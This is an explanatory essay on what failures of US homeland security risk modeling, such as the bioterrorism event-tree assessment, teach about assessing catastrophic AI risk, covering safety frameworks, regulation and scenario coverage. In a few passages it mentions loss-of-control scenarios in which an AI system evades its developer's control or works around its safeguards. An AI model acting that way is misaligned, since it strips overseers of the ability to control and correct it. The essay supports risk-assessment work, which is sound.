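# What failures of homeland security risk modeling teach about assessing catastrophic AI risk

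## The homeland security models and the AI assessments compared with them

Risk assessment means estimating how likely a harmful event is and how much damage it would do, usually to decide where to spend money or whether to permit an activity. Engineers developed its numerical methods for floods, nuclear reactors and aircraft. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), created in 2002, applied those methods to terrorism. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, and the governments that regulate them, are now trying to apply them to the worst harms those systems could cause: biological or chemical attacks carried out with AI help, damaging cyberattacks, and AI systems that act outside anyone's control.

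In both fields, the events that matter most have happened rarely or never, so nobody can estimate their rates from past cases. DHS faced this problem about twenty years before AI developers did. It built models anyway, and expert committees later published detailed reviews of several of them.

### Why the department turned to formulas

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Risk Management and Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2007), the Homeland Security Act of 2002 and other government documents gave DHS the job of coordinating the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems and ports, and of using risk management to set priorities. A dispute over money then made risk assessment urgent.

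In fiscal year 2004, Wyoming received $14.4 million from the Department of Homeland Security's main state grant program, New York $78.8 million and California $134 million. That was $28.34 per resident in Wyoming, $4.10 in New York and $3.73 in California, although terrorists had repeatedly attacked or plotted against targets in the two larger states. *The Department of Homeland Security's Risk Assessment Methodology* (2007), a Congressional Research Service report, recounts the dispute over how to distribute the grants and the formulas that resulted. In July 2004 the 9/11 Commission said federal help should be based "strictly on an assessment of risks and vulnerabilities" and that Congress should not use the money as a pork barrel. Michael Chertoff, who took over the department in February 2005, promised to set its priorities according to risk.

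Officials changed the grant formula twice in these years. Up to fiscal year 2003 they equated risk with population. For 2004 and 2005 they added scores for threat, critical infrastructure and population density. From 2006 they multiplied threat by vulnerability by consequence. When the scores are added, a state full of dams and refineries scores high even if nobody would ever attack it. Multiplying prevents this, because a very low threat lowers the whole product. In practice, DHS could not tell how vulnerability differed from state to state, so by 2007 it was giving every applicant a vulnerability of one, and only threat and consequence affected the result.

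By the end of the decade, DHS was using risk models for grants and also to decide which sites to protect, which chemical plants to regulate, which biological agents to prepare for and how to price flood insurance.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

In *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), Henry Willis and colleagues at RAND, a nonprofit research organization, defined the three terms so that an analyst could put numbers on them. Threat is the probability that someone attacks a specific target in a specific way within a specified period. Vulnerability is the probability that the attack does damage, given that it takes place. Consequence is the expected size of the damage, given that the attack takes place and does some. Risk is the product:

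Risk = P(attack) × P(damage | attack) × E(damage | an attack that does damage)

P means probability, and the vertical bar means "given". E means expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The result is in units of harm per period, such as deaths or dollars a year, and each kind of harm needs its own calculation.

In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the analyst splits an event into steps, gives each step a probability and combines them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the method's first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident from the chances of many smaller failures. One of PRA's main tools is the event tree, a branching diagram of what can follow a first event, with a probability on each branch. Each path from the root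 to a tip is one scenario, and multiplying the probabilities along the path gives the probability of that scenario. The risk is the sum of the damage from every scenario, each weighted by its probability.

In an example with invented numbers, a bus depot faces a 2 percent chance of attempted arson each year. Guards stop 60 percent of attempts. If an intruder gets in and starts a fire, the sprinklers put it out 75 percent of the time.

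| Scenario | Chance in a year | Damage | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards stop the intruder | 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012 | $0 | $0 |
| Fire starts, sprinklers put it out | 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.006 | $200,000 | $1,200 |
| Fire starts, sprinklers fail | 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.002 | $4 million | $8,000 |

The total is $9,200 a year. The three-term formula gives the same answer: threat is 0.02, vulnerability is 0.4, and consequence is the average damage of a fire that does start, $1.15 million. (No actual year will cost $9,200. Most will cost nothing, and about one in 500 will cost $4 million.)

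A fire insurer could supply decent figures for the sprinklers, but the 2 percent has no such source. It also isn't a fixed property of the depot. An arsonist who sees new guards may pick another building, in which case a change in vulnerability has changed the threat. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) made this objection. (The council is the arm of the US National Academies that advised the government on technical questions.) The review accepted that treating risk as some function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, R = f(T, V, C), is a good way to organize the problem, but it rejected simply multiplying the three terms to calculate terrorism risk.

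### What the department built, and the verdict of 2010

Congress had asked for that review. DHS counted about 60 risk models and processes at the time, too many to examine. The National Research Council committee therefore chose six that were at least somewhat mature, had some documentation and served a major purpose.

The oldest homeland security models are those for natural hazards. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of DHS, uses long records of stream flow to estimate how often rivers flood. It relies on these estimates to draw flood maps and set rates for the National Flood Insurance Program. A software package called HAZUS estimates losses from floods, earthquakes and hurricane winds.

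FEMA also runs the grant formulas. In 2008 it awarded more than 6,000 homeland security grants worth over $7 billion, and more than half of its grant money went through programs that used some form of risk analysis. The National Research Council committee reported that, for most of these programs, FEMA weighted threat at 20 percent and consequence at 80 percent. Population dominated the consequence term, so the formula came close to using population as a surrogate for risk, which was roughly the approach the department had started with in 2002.

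To assess critical infrastructure, DHS sent security advisors to individual sites for assessments that took about 40 hours on average. Experts scored and weighted protections such as fences, gates and access control, and analysts averaged the results into a vulnerability index for a facility or for a whole cluster, such as the bridges of New York City. DHS wanted to see whether spending on protection had lowered vulnerability.

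The Terrorism Risk Assessment and Management tool (TRAM) is software for ports, transit agencies and other transport operators. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey began developing it before DHS existed. An operator's own staff work through six steps, from ranking their most critical assets to estimating what an attack on each would do. TRAM gives them a chart that compares scenarios by likelihood and consequence, and they can then weigh protective measures against their cost.

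The most ambitious system was the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment (BTRA), which DHS itself called the Biological Threat Risk Assessment. A 2004 presidential directive called for an assessment of biological threats every two years to guide investment in biodefense. The 2006 version covered the deliberate release of 28 biological agents. It used a 17-stage event tree, a separate casualty model, and experts' probabilities, including probabilities for what terrorists would choose to do. *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, a 2008 National Academies review, says that analysts ranked the agents in three groups, most, less and least worrisome, by estimated deaths.

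The sixth item, the Integrated Risk Management Framework, was a set of common terms and procedures rather than a model, and DHS was still drafting it.

Chemical plants came under a separate program that the committee looked at but did not review in depth. From 2007, DHS used risk to decide which plants to regulate and sorted those plants into four tiers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, describes the program's history in *Chemical Security* (2026). By 2023, DHS had designated about 3,200 of some 45,000 facilities as high-risk, mainly based on the quantities and concentrations of dangerous chemicals they held. The program ended in July 2023, when its legal authority expired.

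The National Research Council committee judged the natural hazard models to be "near the state of the art", because they drew on extensive data and analysts had checked them against real events. It found no other DHS method "yet adequate for supporting DHS decision making", because nobody had tested the validity and reliability of those methods. It also doubted that the department was on course to develop adequate ones.

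Calling a model untested is a weaker criticism than calling it wrong, and the committee did not judge all the systems alike. The committee thought the basic framework was sound but the execution was in many cases seriously deficient. It found the grant programs reasonably run, given their political constraints, and thought the infrastructure analyses might be useful. The Port Authority was satisfied with TRAM, but the committee found the model's complexity unjustified and saw no validation. The BTRA received the harshest criticism. An earlier National Research Council committee, which reviewed it in 2008, had found errors in its mathematics and statistics and a mistaken way of representing terrorists. That committee had advised against basing any decision on the BTRA until DHS fixed the problems. Two years later, the second committee judged the department's repairs incremental.

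This verdict is limited because it covers only six systems and describes DHS in 2010. But the committee chose the sample to favor more mature work, so the systems it left out were probably no better on average.

### How developers and governments assess severe AI risk

Most assessments of severe AI risk produce a judgment about whether a system can do certain dangerous things, and a plan for what follows if it can, rather than a probability.

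The plan usually takes the form of a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on testing for severe risks and responding to them. ("Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day.) Sixteen developers signed a set of safety commitments around the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and companies have since published frameworks of this kind. The central part of a framework is its capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. A typical threshold concerns uplift, which is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available tools. Jackson and colleagues point out that most thresholds are qualitative. The concern behind a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" in making a biological weapon is right, but two assessors could disagree about whether the same test results meet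 that threshold.

Developers test a model to find out whether it has reached a threshold, often using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scores. Government bodies test models too. The UK's AI Security Institute runs them in cyber ranges, which are practice networks that resemble real ones more closely than a list of questions does. All these tests measure ability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capability scores as "input parameters to a risk model, not the output", a distinction that a DHS analyst would recognize. The scores don't measure how many people would try to misuse the model, what defenses they would meet, or how much harm would follow.

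Two kinds of document are meant to bridge that gap by argument. In a risk report, a developer states how large it judges the severe risks from its models to be and explains why. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Touzet and colleagues hold that safety cases cannot replace risk modeling, because the people who write them do not aim to cover every scenario or to estimate each one's likelihood and severity. Jackson and colleagues regard the two as complementary, with the numbers from a risk model serving as evidence in a safety case.

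Quantitative risk models are the newest form of AI risk assessment and the most similar to what DHS built. Touzet and colleagues define risk modeling as scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, combined with risk estimation, which assigns those steps a likelihood and a severity. Malcolm Murray and colleagues proposed a six-step method of this kind in 2025, and a companion study applied it to AI-enabled cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables feeding into it. They intend it to show whether a threat has crossed a level that should trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment. Another group has adapted PRA to AI, using bands of risk instead of single probabilities. All of this work is at an early stage. When Jackson and colleagues gathered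 22 experts to discuss it, the meeting produced a long list of open questions, some of them basic, such as which kind of diagram suits which kind of risk.

Legislators have started to require assessments. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to adopt safety frameworks for severe harms.

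The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and significantly affects the EU market through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act's duties for developers of such models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet these duties. Measure 3.3 of the Code calls on signatories to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. The Code does not define "state of the art", and Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on which methods qualify.

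California's definition specifies how severe an outcome must be but gives no figure for its probability. The European definition gives no figure for either. A developer that complies with both must therefore still decide alone what level of risk is too high. The history of the DHS grants suggests that more detailed wording might not have solved this. In 2007 Congress required FEMA by law to evaluate risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and listed what consequence had to include. But FEMA lacked the staff and time to assess every applicant's vulnerability, so it kept the vulnerability term at one.

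### How far the comparison reaches

AI risk assessments closely resemble homeland security models when they cover deliberate misuse. Murray and colleagues break each scenario into the frequency of the events that start it, the probability that the attacker completes the steps leading to harm, and the size of the harm. In homeland security models, these are called threat, vulnerability and consequence. Biological and chemical attacks also rank high among the concerns in both fields. The National Research Council committee explained that terrorism is harder to analyze than floods because the historical record contains almost none of the worst attacks and because attackers watch the defenses and adjust. Both difficulties also apply to attacks planned with an AI system's help.

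One difference in misuse cases is that the AI assessor usually wants to know how much the risk changes. Suppose a new gadget raises an intruder's chance of getting past the depot's guards from 0.4 to 0.5. The expected loss rises from $9,200 to $11,500 a year. If the gadget instead left the intruder's chances unchanged but made arson look so easy that attempts doubled, the expected loss would rise to $18,400. A trial of the gadget at a mock depot would detect the better odds of getting in but miss the extra attempts. The companion study on cyberattacks tries to allow for this by estimating uplift separately for the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success at each step and the size of the harm.

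Either way, the assessor needs the $9,200 as a starting figure. For AI and biological weapons, the corresponding figure is the risk of bioterrorism without AI, which is very close to what the BTRA was supposed to estimate. Any error in that baseline will carry over into an AI risk model that estimates expected deaths. Jackson and colleagues note that the baseline is also getting harder to observe for cyber, chemical and biological attacks, because attackers increasingly have AI help that nobody records. However, AI developers can run their model through a task thousands of times. DHS could do nothing comparable with a terrorist group, so it had much less evidence to work with than developers have about what their models can do.

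The homeland security models fit loss of control less well, where an AI system itself evades safeguards or pursues aims its developers did not intend. There is no outside attacker whose attempts can be counted, so it is unclear whether "threat" should measure the chance that a system has such aims, the chance that it acts on them, or something else. Older branches of risk assessment do not offer a ready replacement. Norman Rasmussen, who led the 1975 reactor study, warned in 1976 that its methods assumed failures were basically random, and that deliberate human action broke this assumption. An AI system working around its safeguards would break it too, even though the system is engineered, as a reactor is. Developers of large AI models also cannot yet list a model's parts and the ways each might fail, as reactor designers could for a reactor.

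DHS's experience also offers lessons about risks without an attacker. The National Research Council committee gave the example of the fragile levees in the delta east of San Francisco. An earthquake there could let salt water into the supply that provides 60 percent of the Los Angeles region's fresh water, and the interruption might last nine months. No adversary is involved and the physics is familiar, but nothing like it has happened, and the committee thought that analyzing such an event shared many features with analyzing terrorism. The lack of a historical record causes much of the difficulty even without an adversary, and loss of control of AI has no such record either.

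The comparison is also weak because AI technology changes so quickly. DHS assumed that revising the BTRA every two years would keep it current, and its infrastructure analysts used the same attack scenarios year after year, with modifications. Terrorism changes too, and the committee criticized DHS for having no formal process for updating those scenarios. The problem is more severe in AI because a new model can arrive within months of the last and shift several of the probabilities at once. FEMA can check a flood map against later floods, but an estimate for an AI model may be out of date before there is anything to compare it with.

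## Choosing the decision and the range of risks to cover

A risk assessment should start from a decision that somebody has to make. That decision determines which harms to count, how far ahead to look and how exact the answer needs to be. Several DHS studies did not start from a decision.

The National Infrastructure Simulation and Analysis Center, which supplied most of DHS's estimates of infrastructure damage, told the National Research Council committee that it had developed 70 to 80 models and tools. One new project explored the effects of an earthquake along the New Madrid fault zone in the central United States. Leaders of the center and of the DHS office that used its work could give no reason for commissioning the project except to build new modeling capabilities. The committee saw no documented analysis to support ranking such an earthquake among DHS's top concerns. Two other studies,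 of a hurricane hitting the Houston area and of a flu outbreak, dealt with dangers DHS plainly cared about, but the committee could not connect them to a real decision either. The committee thought the center did this work with skill, so better modeling would not have solved the problem.

The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, by contrast, used TRAM to decide how to protect one of its facilities against a bomb. DHS simulated the blast for the Port Authority and found that the damage could be worse than the Port Authority's engineers had judged by intuition. The TRAM team then estimated how much several combinations of structural reinforcement and physical security would each reduce the risk, and the Port Authority's leaders chose one that fit their budget and risk tolerance. The committee had serious reservations about TRAM as a model, but in this case its users knew how they would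 use the results.

The decision-maker's responsibilities also limit which harms an assessment covers. The Port Authority did not try to model wider social disruption, because its job was to minimize physical damage at its own facilities. The National Research Council committee accepted that this might be good analysis for the agency's managers but found it inadequate for judging the full risk of an attack. Assessments sometimes leave out a harm because nobody knows how to measure it. DHS at first listed national icons, such as the Statue of Liberty, as critical infrastructure, but it seems to have removed them over time because it was unclear what measure of damage to use.

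AI developers and governments likewise need different risk estimates. A developer deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to know how much that model would add to the risk. A government deciding how much vaccine to stockpile needs to know the total risk, including what other developers' models contribute. The added risk could be small for every model on the market even when the total is large.

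Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus among their workshop's experts that assessing AI risk will require several models rather than one. An assessor checking whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold needs a model that is clearest near that threshold. Choosing the most effective safeguard requires a model that represents the causal steps accurately. Two such models could give very different figures for annual damage and still rank the same safeguard first.

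### One scale or several measures

An assessor who covers more than one kind of risk has to decide how to compare them. An integrated assessment converts every risk to a common measure, such as expected dollars lost per year, and combines them. A comparative assessment keeps the risks separate and shows them side by side on several measures.

Suppose the bus depot from the earlier example also stands near a river, and that a flood with a 1 percent chance each year would cost $920,000. The expected loss is $9,200 a year, the same as for arson, so an integrated assessment would rank the two risks as equal. A comparative assessment would also show that the flood figure comes from decades of river measurements, while the arson figure comes largely from a guess. It would show too that a fire is more likely than a flood to kill the night staff, and that new guards might send an arsonist elsewhere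 but wouldn't reduce the flood risk.

DHS was moving toward integrated risk assessments when the National Research Council committee examined it. A presidential directive had ordered a single assessment of biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear terrorism, and TRAM's developers were extending the tool to accidents and natural hazards on a common scale. The committee called the emphasis on integration unwise. It concluded that terrorism and natural disasters "cannot be combined in one meaningful indicator of risk" and advised DHS not to attempt an integrated assessment of everything it did.

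The committee's reasons included terrorists' ability to adapt and the thin record of past attacks. The social consequences of terrorism are also hard to analyze, and they depend partly on how strongly the public and the government react. The department's models rested on different assumptions, so adding their outputs would have combined unlike quantities. The committee noted that even comparing earthquakes and floods on a single piece of land raises difficult questions.

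DHS had taken some of its ideas from banks and insurers, which combine their risks. These firms can use a single measure called economic capital, the money a firm must hold to keep operating and survive the worst cases. The committee found no equivalent for homeland security. It noted that most companies outside finance use several measures, such as the time needed to restore operations or the number of temporary staff required.

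The department's risk management office disagreed. Its 2009 working paper concluded that "it is possible to compare terrorism risk with natural hazard risk", though it conceded that using the same scale might be a problem. The National Research Council committee agreed about the scale but rejected the implication that DHS should go ahead with such comparisons. The office had based its conclusion on an informal poll of self-selected risk analysts, and the committee read their answers as describing a research frontier rather than an established method.

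The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. The committee encouraged DHS to compare risks on separate measures, as long as it had a decision in mind and did not force the results onto one plot. It objected to calculating an exchange rate between hazards. But DHS has a limited budget, and however it divides that budget between flood defenses and counterterrorism, the split implies an exchange rate, even if nobody writes it down. The committee left that judgment to the department's leaders.

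It was more optimistic about combining risks in analyses that compare remedies. Trained epidemiologists and good laboratories help against both a biological attack and a natural epidemic, so an analyst can count both benefits in one quantitative model.

### The department's own comparisons

DHS completed its first national comparison the year after the review. *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (Department of Homeland Security, 2011) describes how the exercise was meant to identify the abilities the country needed for a new National Preparedness Goal that a presidential directive had called for. Federal agencies and the intelligence community listed 23 events, from wildfires and dam failures to nuclear terrorism. About half had an explicit minimum size. For example, an earthquake counted if it caused more than $100 million in direct losses, and a dam failure if it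 killed at least one person.

For each event they quantified, analysts gave low, best and high estimates of how often it would happen and how much harm it would do. They kept six kinds of harm separate: deaths, injuries and illnesses, direct economic costs, social displacement, psychological distress and environmental damage. They judged it infeasible to combine the six, so they put no dollar value on a death and gave no event an overall score. To avoid implying more precision than the evidence supported, they compared events only to within a factor of ten. They discussed some events, such as severe space weather, without numbers.

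DHS thus compared terrorism with natural hazards, as its risk office had wanted, but without the single indicator that the National Research Council committee had warned against. It acknowledged that the method did not represent terrorists changing tactics in response to defenses, and that where analysts relied on historical data, they might have understated rare, very damaging events. Both weaknesses matter for catastrophic risk. Outsiders can't check the comparison because most of the results are classified. Published documents titled *Strategic National Risk Assessment (SNRA)* include findings and a technical appendix from a 2015 update.

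DHS made a second series of comparisons for its strategic planning. In 2011 GAO reported that DHS planned a national risk assessment as part of its next Quadrennial Homeland Security Review, a strategy document. The result was the Homeland Security National Risk Characterization, first issued in 2014. For the next edition, Willis, Tighe and colleagues at RAND designed a repeatable method (*Homeland Security National Risk Characterization*, 2018). They screened candidates with five questions, including whether DHS had a major role in reducing the risk and whether the harm could be significant. The final list of 28 threats and hazards included continuing problems such as drug trafficking, which the 2011 assessment had left out because they have no clear beginning or end.

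RAND's team described each item by seven kinds of consequence and three aspects of uncertainty: frequency, predictability and the precision of the estimates. They gave both the yearly average and the worst single episode for deaths, injuries and economic damage. This distinguishes a hazard that kills a few people every year from one that might kill a hundred thousand once.

In *Assessing Homeland Security Risks*, Lundberg and Willis (2015) made such a comparison for ten hazards, describing them on 17 attributes with estimates drawn from 137 documents. They rounded every number to one significant digit and gave a lower and an upper bound. For some hazards the bounds differed by a factor of a hundred or even a thousand, and the ranges were generally widest for terrorism. They concluded that the numbers alone were too imprecise to tell many of the risks apart.

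RAND researchers therefore asked people to rank the hazards after studying the evidence. RAND's *Overview of the Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* describes the method. Participants rank the hazards alone, discuss and rank them as a group, and then each give a final ranking, which may differ from the group's. The researchers tried this with 26 members of the public in three workshops and compared the results with a survey of 528 people who had read only a short summary and a data table. Workshop participants ranked cyberattacks last, with an average rank of 9.2 out of 10, while survey respondents gave them an average rank of 5.0. The workshop rankings also correlated more closely with average deaths per year, at 0.83 compared with 0.35 for the survey (1 would be a perfect match).

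This is decent evidence that discussion makes people use the information they receive, but it doesn't show that the rankings are right. The participants were a small convenience sample, and if a summary sheet understates a hazard by a factor of a hundred, even a careful group will rank it too low. The low rank for cyberattacks reflected data that Lundberg and Willis gathered in 2010 and early 2011. The RAND presenters called the comparison feasible but "very hard to do".

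### Where AI fits among the hazards

AI became part of homeland security risk assessment through the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, in which Congress told DHS and FEMA to assess risks to human civilization over the next 30 years. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) carried out that assessment at RAND in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, reviewing published research on six hazards and asking the same questions about each.

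| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | About one eruption every 15,000 years | Geologic record, with gaps |
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | About one impact every 10 million years | Geologic record and astronomical observations |
| Climate change | Less than a 1 percent chance of warming above 4°C | Strong for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades |
| Nuclear war | From negligible to over 80 percent this century | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
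| Severe pandemic | No overall figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for engineered ones |
| AI | No figure; "deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modeling |

The RAND team chose not to center the report on probabilities. The evidence was too sparse for several of the hazards, and they doubted that structured questioning of experts would help with risks so new or poorly understood. They also argued that ranking such different processes by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". Instead, they described how each catastrophe could unfold, which parts of the causal chain scientists understand, and where someone could intervene. They warned readers not to mistake low confidence in an estimate for a low probability.

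AI did not fit neatly into this format. The other five hazards do physical damage directly, while AI, in the view of Willis and colleagues, mainly amplifies other risks, either by helping malicious people or by failing inside systems that matter. An engineered pandemic started with AI help therefore belongs under two headings, and adding up the rows would count it twice. RAND's 2018 screening questions would have avoided this by excluding anything that merely changes other hazards. Their example was climate change, which alters exposure to floods and hurricanes. By that rule, AI-assisted attacks would appear only as higher estimates for biological weapons or cyberattacks, but an AI system acting outside human control could still qualify as a hazard of its own.

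The 2024 assessment found no compelling evidence that AI could take power from humanity within 30 years and described such scenarios as thought exercises. That judgment has dated quickly. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, also published by RAND, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) list loss of human control alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons as a catastrophic harm of growing concern. They started from the choice policymakers face by asking 24 experts which legal and policy measures would best reduce such risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies threat, vulnerability and consequence to AI as a working model and discusses AI as a source of threat in terms of capability, intent and control.

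In 2024, Willis and colleagues marked response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI because the pathways to catastrophe were too uncertain. But in their section on pandemics, they recommend developing medical countermeasures faster, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI. If they had started from the available remedies, as the 2010 committee suggested, they would have counted that benefit toward AI preparedness.

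Other government assessments covered a narrower range of risks. In June 2024 DHS published a report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The department warned that wide access to advanced AI could make it easier for hostile actors to plan and carry out attacks with these weapons, according to *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (Bloomberg Government, 2024). That scope suits an agency responsible for stopping such attacks, but it largely leaves out harm that an AI system causes without a human attacker.

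Federal agencies also assessed AI risks to each sector of critical infrastructure, such as energy and water. The Government Accountability Office reviewed these assessments in December 2024 and found that all of them identified uses of AI, but none fully evaluated both how likely a harm was and how bad it would be. As a result, none could fully match safeguards to risks. A list of possible problems may be a reasonable first draft, but an agency can't use it to decide which to deal with first.

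The British government separates sudden events from slow ones. Its National Risk Register plots acute risks, such as a pandemic or a terrorist attack, by likelihood and impact. The 2023 edition treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing challenge that wears down security or the economy over time, and did not plot it. In 2025 the government moved such risks into a separate Chronic Risks Analysis. Treating AI as a chronic risk makes sense for gradual effects such as the spread of false information, but it suits a sudden AI-enabled attack less well, because planners who look only at the acute risks may not see how AI changes them.

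### The scenarios an assessment leaves out

However an assessor groups the risks, the assessment will cover only some of the ways that harm could come about. The total risk is the sum, over every possible scenario, of its probability times its damage:

Total risk = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ + …

No term can be negative, so leaving some out can only make the sum smaller. If the scenarios do not overlap and their estimates are not too high, the sum is a lower bound, meaning that the true risk is at least that large. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods for assessing AI risk may produce lower bounds, because the range of possible scenarios is vast and modelers select a few.

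At the bus depot, arson and flood together cost an expected $18,400 a year. If the owner will tolerate no more than $15,000, these two scenarios alone make the depot too risky. If the limit is $25,000, the depot could still be too risky, because one forgotten scenario, such as a battery fire in an electric bus, could add $7,000 and push the total over. A lower bound like this can never prove that a system is safe, so a developer who wants to show that a model's risk is below some limit needs an upper bound, which must account for the scenarios nobody modeled.

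A lower bound is more useful for ranking safeguards. Suppose better sprinklers would cut the depot's expected loss from arson by $5,000 a year, and a flood barrier would cut its expected loss from floods by $3,000 a year at the same cost. The sprinklers rank first unless, in the scenarios left out, the barrier would reduce expected losses by more than $2,000 a year beyond what the sprinklers would. Here, including a battery fire, one of the omitted scenarios, would strengthen the case for the sprinklers because they would help with that too. An assessor can often check this roughly without estimating the missing scenarios in detail.

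Jackson and colleagues find no objective criteria for deciding how many scenarios are enough. Even in cybersecurity, where analysts have detailed catalogs of attackers' methods, coverage is partial, and for loss of control there are no past cases from which to build a catalog. DHS had the same difficulty with much more familiar dangers. It acknowledged that its 2011 list of 23 events omitted tornadoes, heat waves and failures of the electric grid.

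Adding every imaginable scenario is not a good answer either. DHS ran red-team exercises, in which staff played terrorists to think of new tactics. The National Research Council committee approved of the exercises but warned that long lists of speculative attacks would add assumptions and could disrupt planning. It wanted DHS to set written criteria for adding an idea to the models, such as a group gaining a new capability or a new technology creating a weakness. The committee thought nobody had yet solved the larger problem of how to model threats that have not emerged.

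Anna Katariina Wisakanto and her coauthors propose an adaptation of PRA for AI that replaces the selection of scenarios with a systematic search. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors go through a classification of an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its means of acting on the world and the areas of life it could affect. They trace how each could lead to harm, and also work backward from the harms to the features that would enable them. This should reveal risks that a list of well-known attacks would leave out, but it will still miss dangers that fit none of the categories.

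### A procedure for setting scope

An assessor can settle the scope in five steps before estimating any probabilities.

1. Write down the decision, who will make it, when, and what the options are. If no plausible result would change the choice, don't do the assessment.
2. List the harms the decision-maker is responsible for, then the harms that fall on others. Name someone who will assess the second group, or include it.
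3. Search for scenarios with a classification and with a red team. Keep a dated list of those left out, with the reason for each and the evidence that would bring it back in. Record AI-assisted attacks either under AI or under the type of attack, so that nobody counts them twice.
4. Choose a few measures of harm and report them separately, including harms that have only a verbal description. Combine them only if the decision requires it, and publish the exchange rates.
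5. Match the claim to the coverage. A partial set of scenarios can support a ranking of safeguards after a check on what the omissions might change. Before anyone uses the total to call a system safe, require an upper bound on the omitted scenarios or a separate argument that they cannot cause serious harm.

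## Modeling an adversary who adapts

After choosing the scenarios, an assessor has to assign a probability to each one. This is difficult because attackers adapt to the defenses they see and may also adapt to what they learn about the assessment.

The National Research Council's *The Critical Contribution of Risk Analysis to Risk Management and Reduction*, a chapter of the 2008 review of the BTRA, gives smallpox as an example. The United States had publicly stockpiled vaccine, and the disease progresses slowly and is easy to diagnose. The committee thought a rational terrorist would therefore be unlikely to choose smallpox over equally difficult attacks that would do more damage. The government bought the vaccine to limit the consequences of an attack. If the committee was right, the purchase also lowered the threat from smallpox and may have raised the threat from other attacks.

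### How the 2006 assessment treated terrorists' choices

In early 2005 DHS considered three methods for the BTRA, asked a panel of technical experts to review them, and chose PRA. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett et al., 2010) describes the decision. Steven Bennett knew about it first-hand because he managed the BTRA for DHS.

Another chapter of the review, the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, explains the event tree, which followed an attack through 17 stages: how often a group tries, what it targets, which agent it picks, and how it obtains, produces, moves and releases that agent. Twelve stages represented terrorists' choices, and the other five the government's chances to intercept the plot or detect the attack. Experts supplied the probabilities for both sides in the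 same way, giving a range for each branch to show their uncertainty.

For each of the 28 agents, the computer set the probability of choosing that agent to one, drew a value for every other branch from the experts' ranges, multiplied along each path and attached an estimate of deaths. It repeated this 500 times to produce an average and a spread. The analysts waited until the end to weight each agent by the probability that terrorists would choose it.

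In theory, one agent's tree could have about 350 million paths, built from as few as 5,448 distinct probabilities. Many paths stopped early, for example because the plotters failed to make the agent or the authorities caught them. The trees DHS reported had between 1,184 and 192,928 scenarios.

Suppose experts think there is a 30 percent chance that terrorists choose agent X, and the government then buys a drug that cures nearly everyone exposed to X. In a model that treats the experts' estimate as a fixed input, expected deaths from X fall, but the probability of X stays at 30 percent until someone asks the experts again, and no other agent becomes more likely. If terrorists would switch to another agent, the model overstates the drug's benefit.

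The 2008 National Research Council committee called this treatment of terrorists a fundamental problem. It wrote that the probability that an adversary takes a particular course "should be an output of analysis, not an input". In its view, analysts should supply what the terrorists want, what resources they have and what they can see of the defenses, and the model should calculate their choice from these inputs. The committee also wanted DHS to drop the stage that allowed for repeated attacks. It argued that a first attack would change every assumption in the model, so the old probabilities would not apply to a second.

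In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), five committee members, including the chair, Gregory Parnell, imagined analysts using the method before September 11, 2001. Experts would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another small probability to its choosing airliners. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant.

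That example is weaker than it seems, because a correct event tree adds up the risk from every possible plot, and any one exact plot should account for only a little of the total. A better criticism is that the BTRA's calculation did not connect the terrorists' choices to the damage. Attackers who want many deaths are more likely to pick the options that cause them, but the calculation did not ensure that its probabilities reflected this.

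### The department's defense

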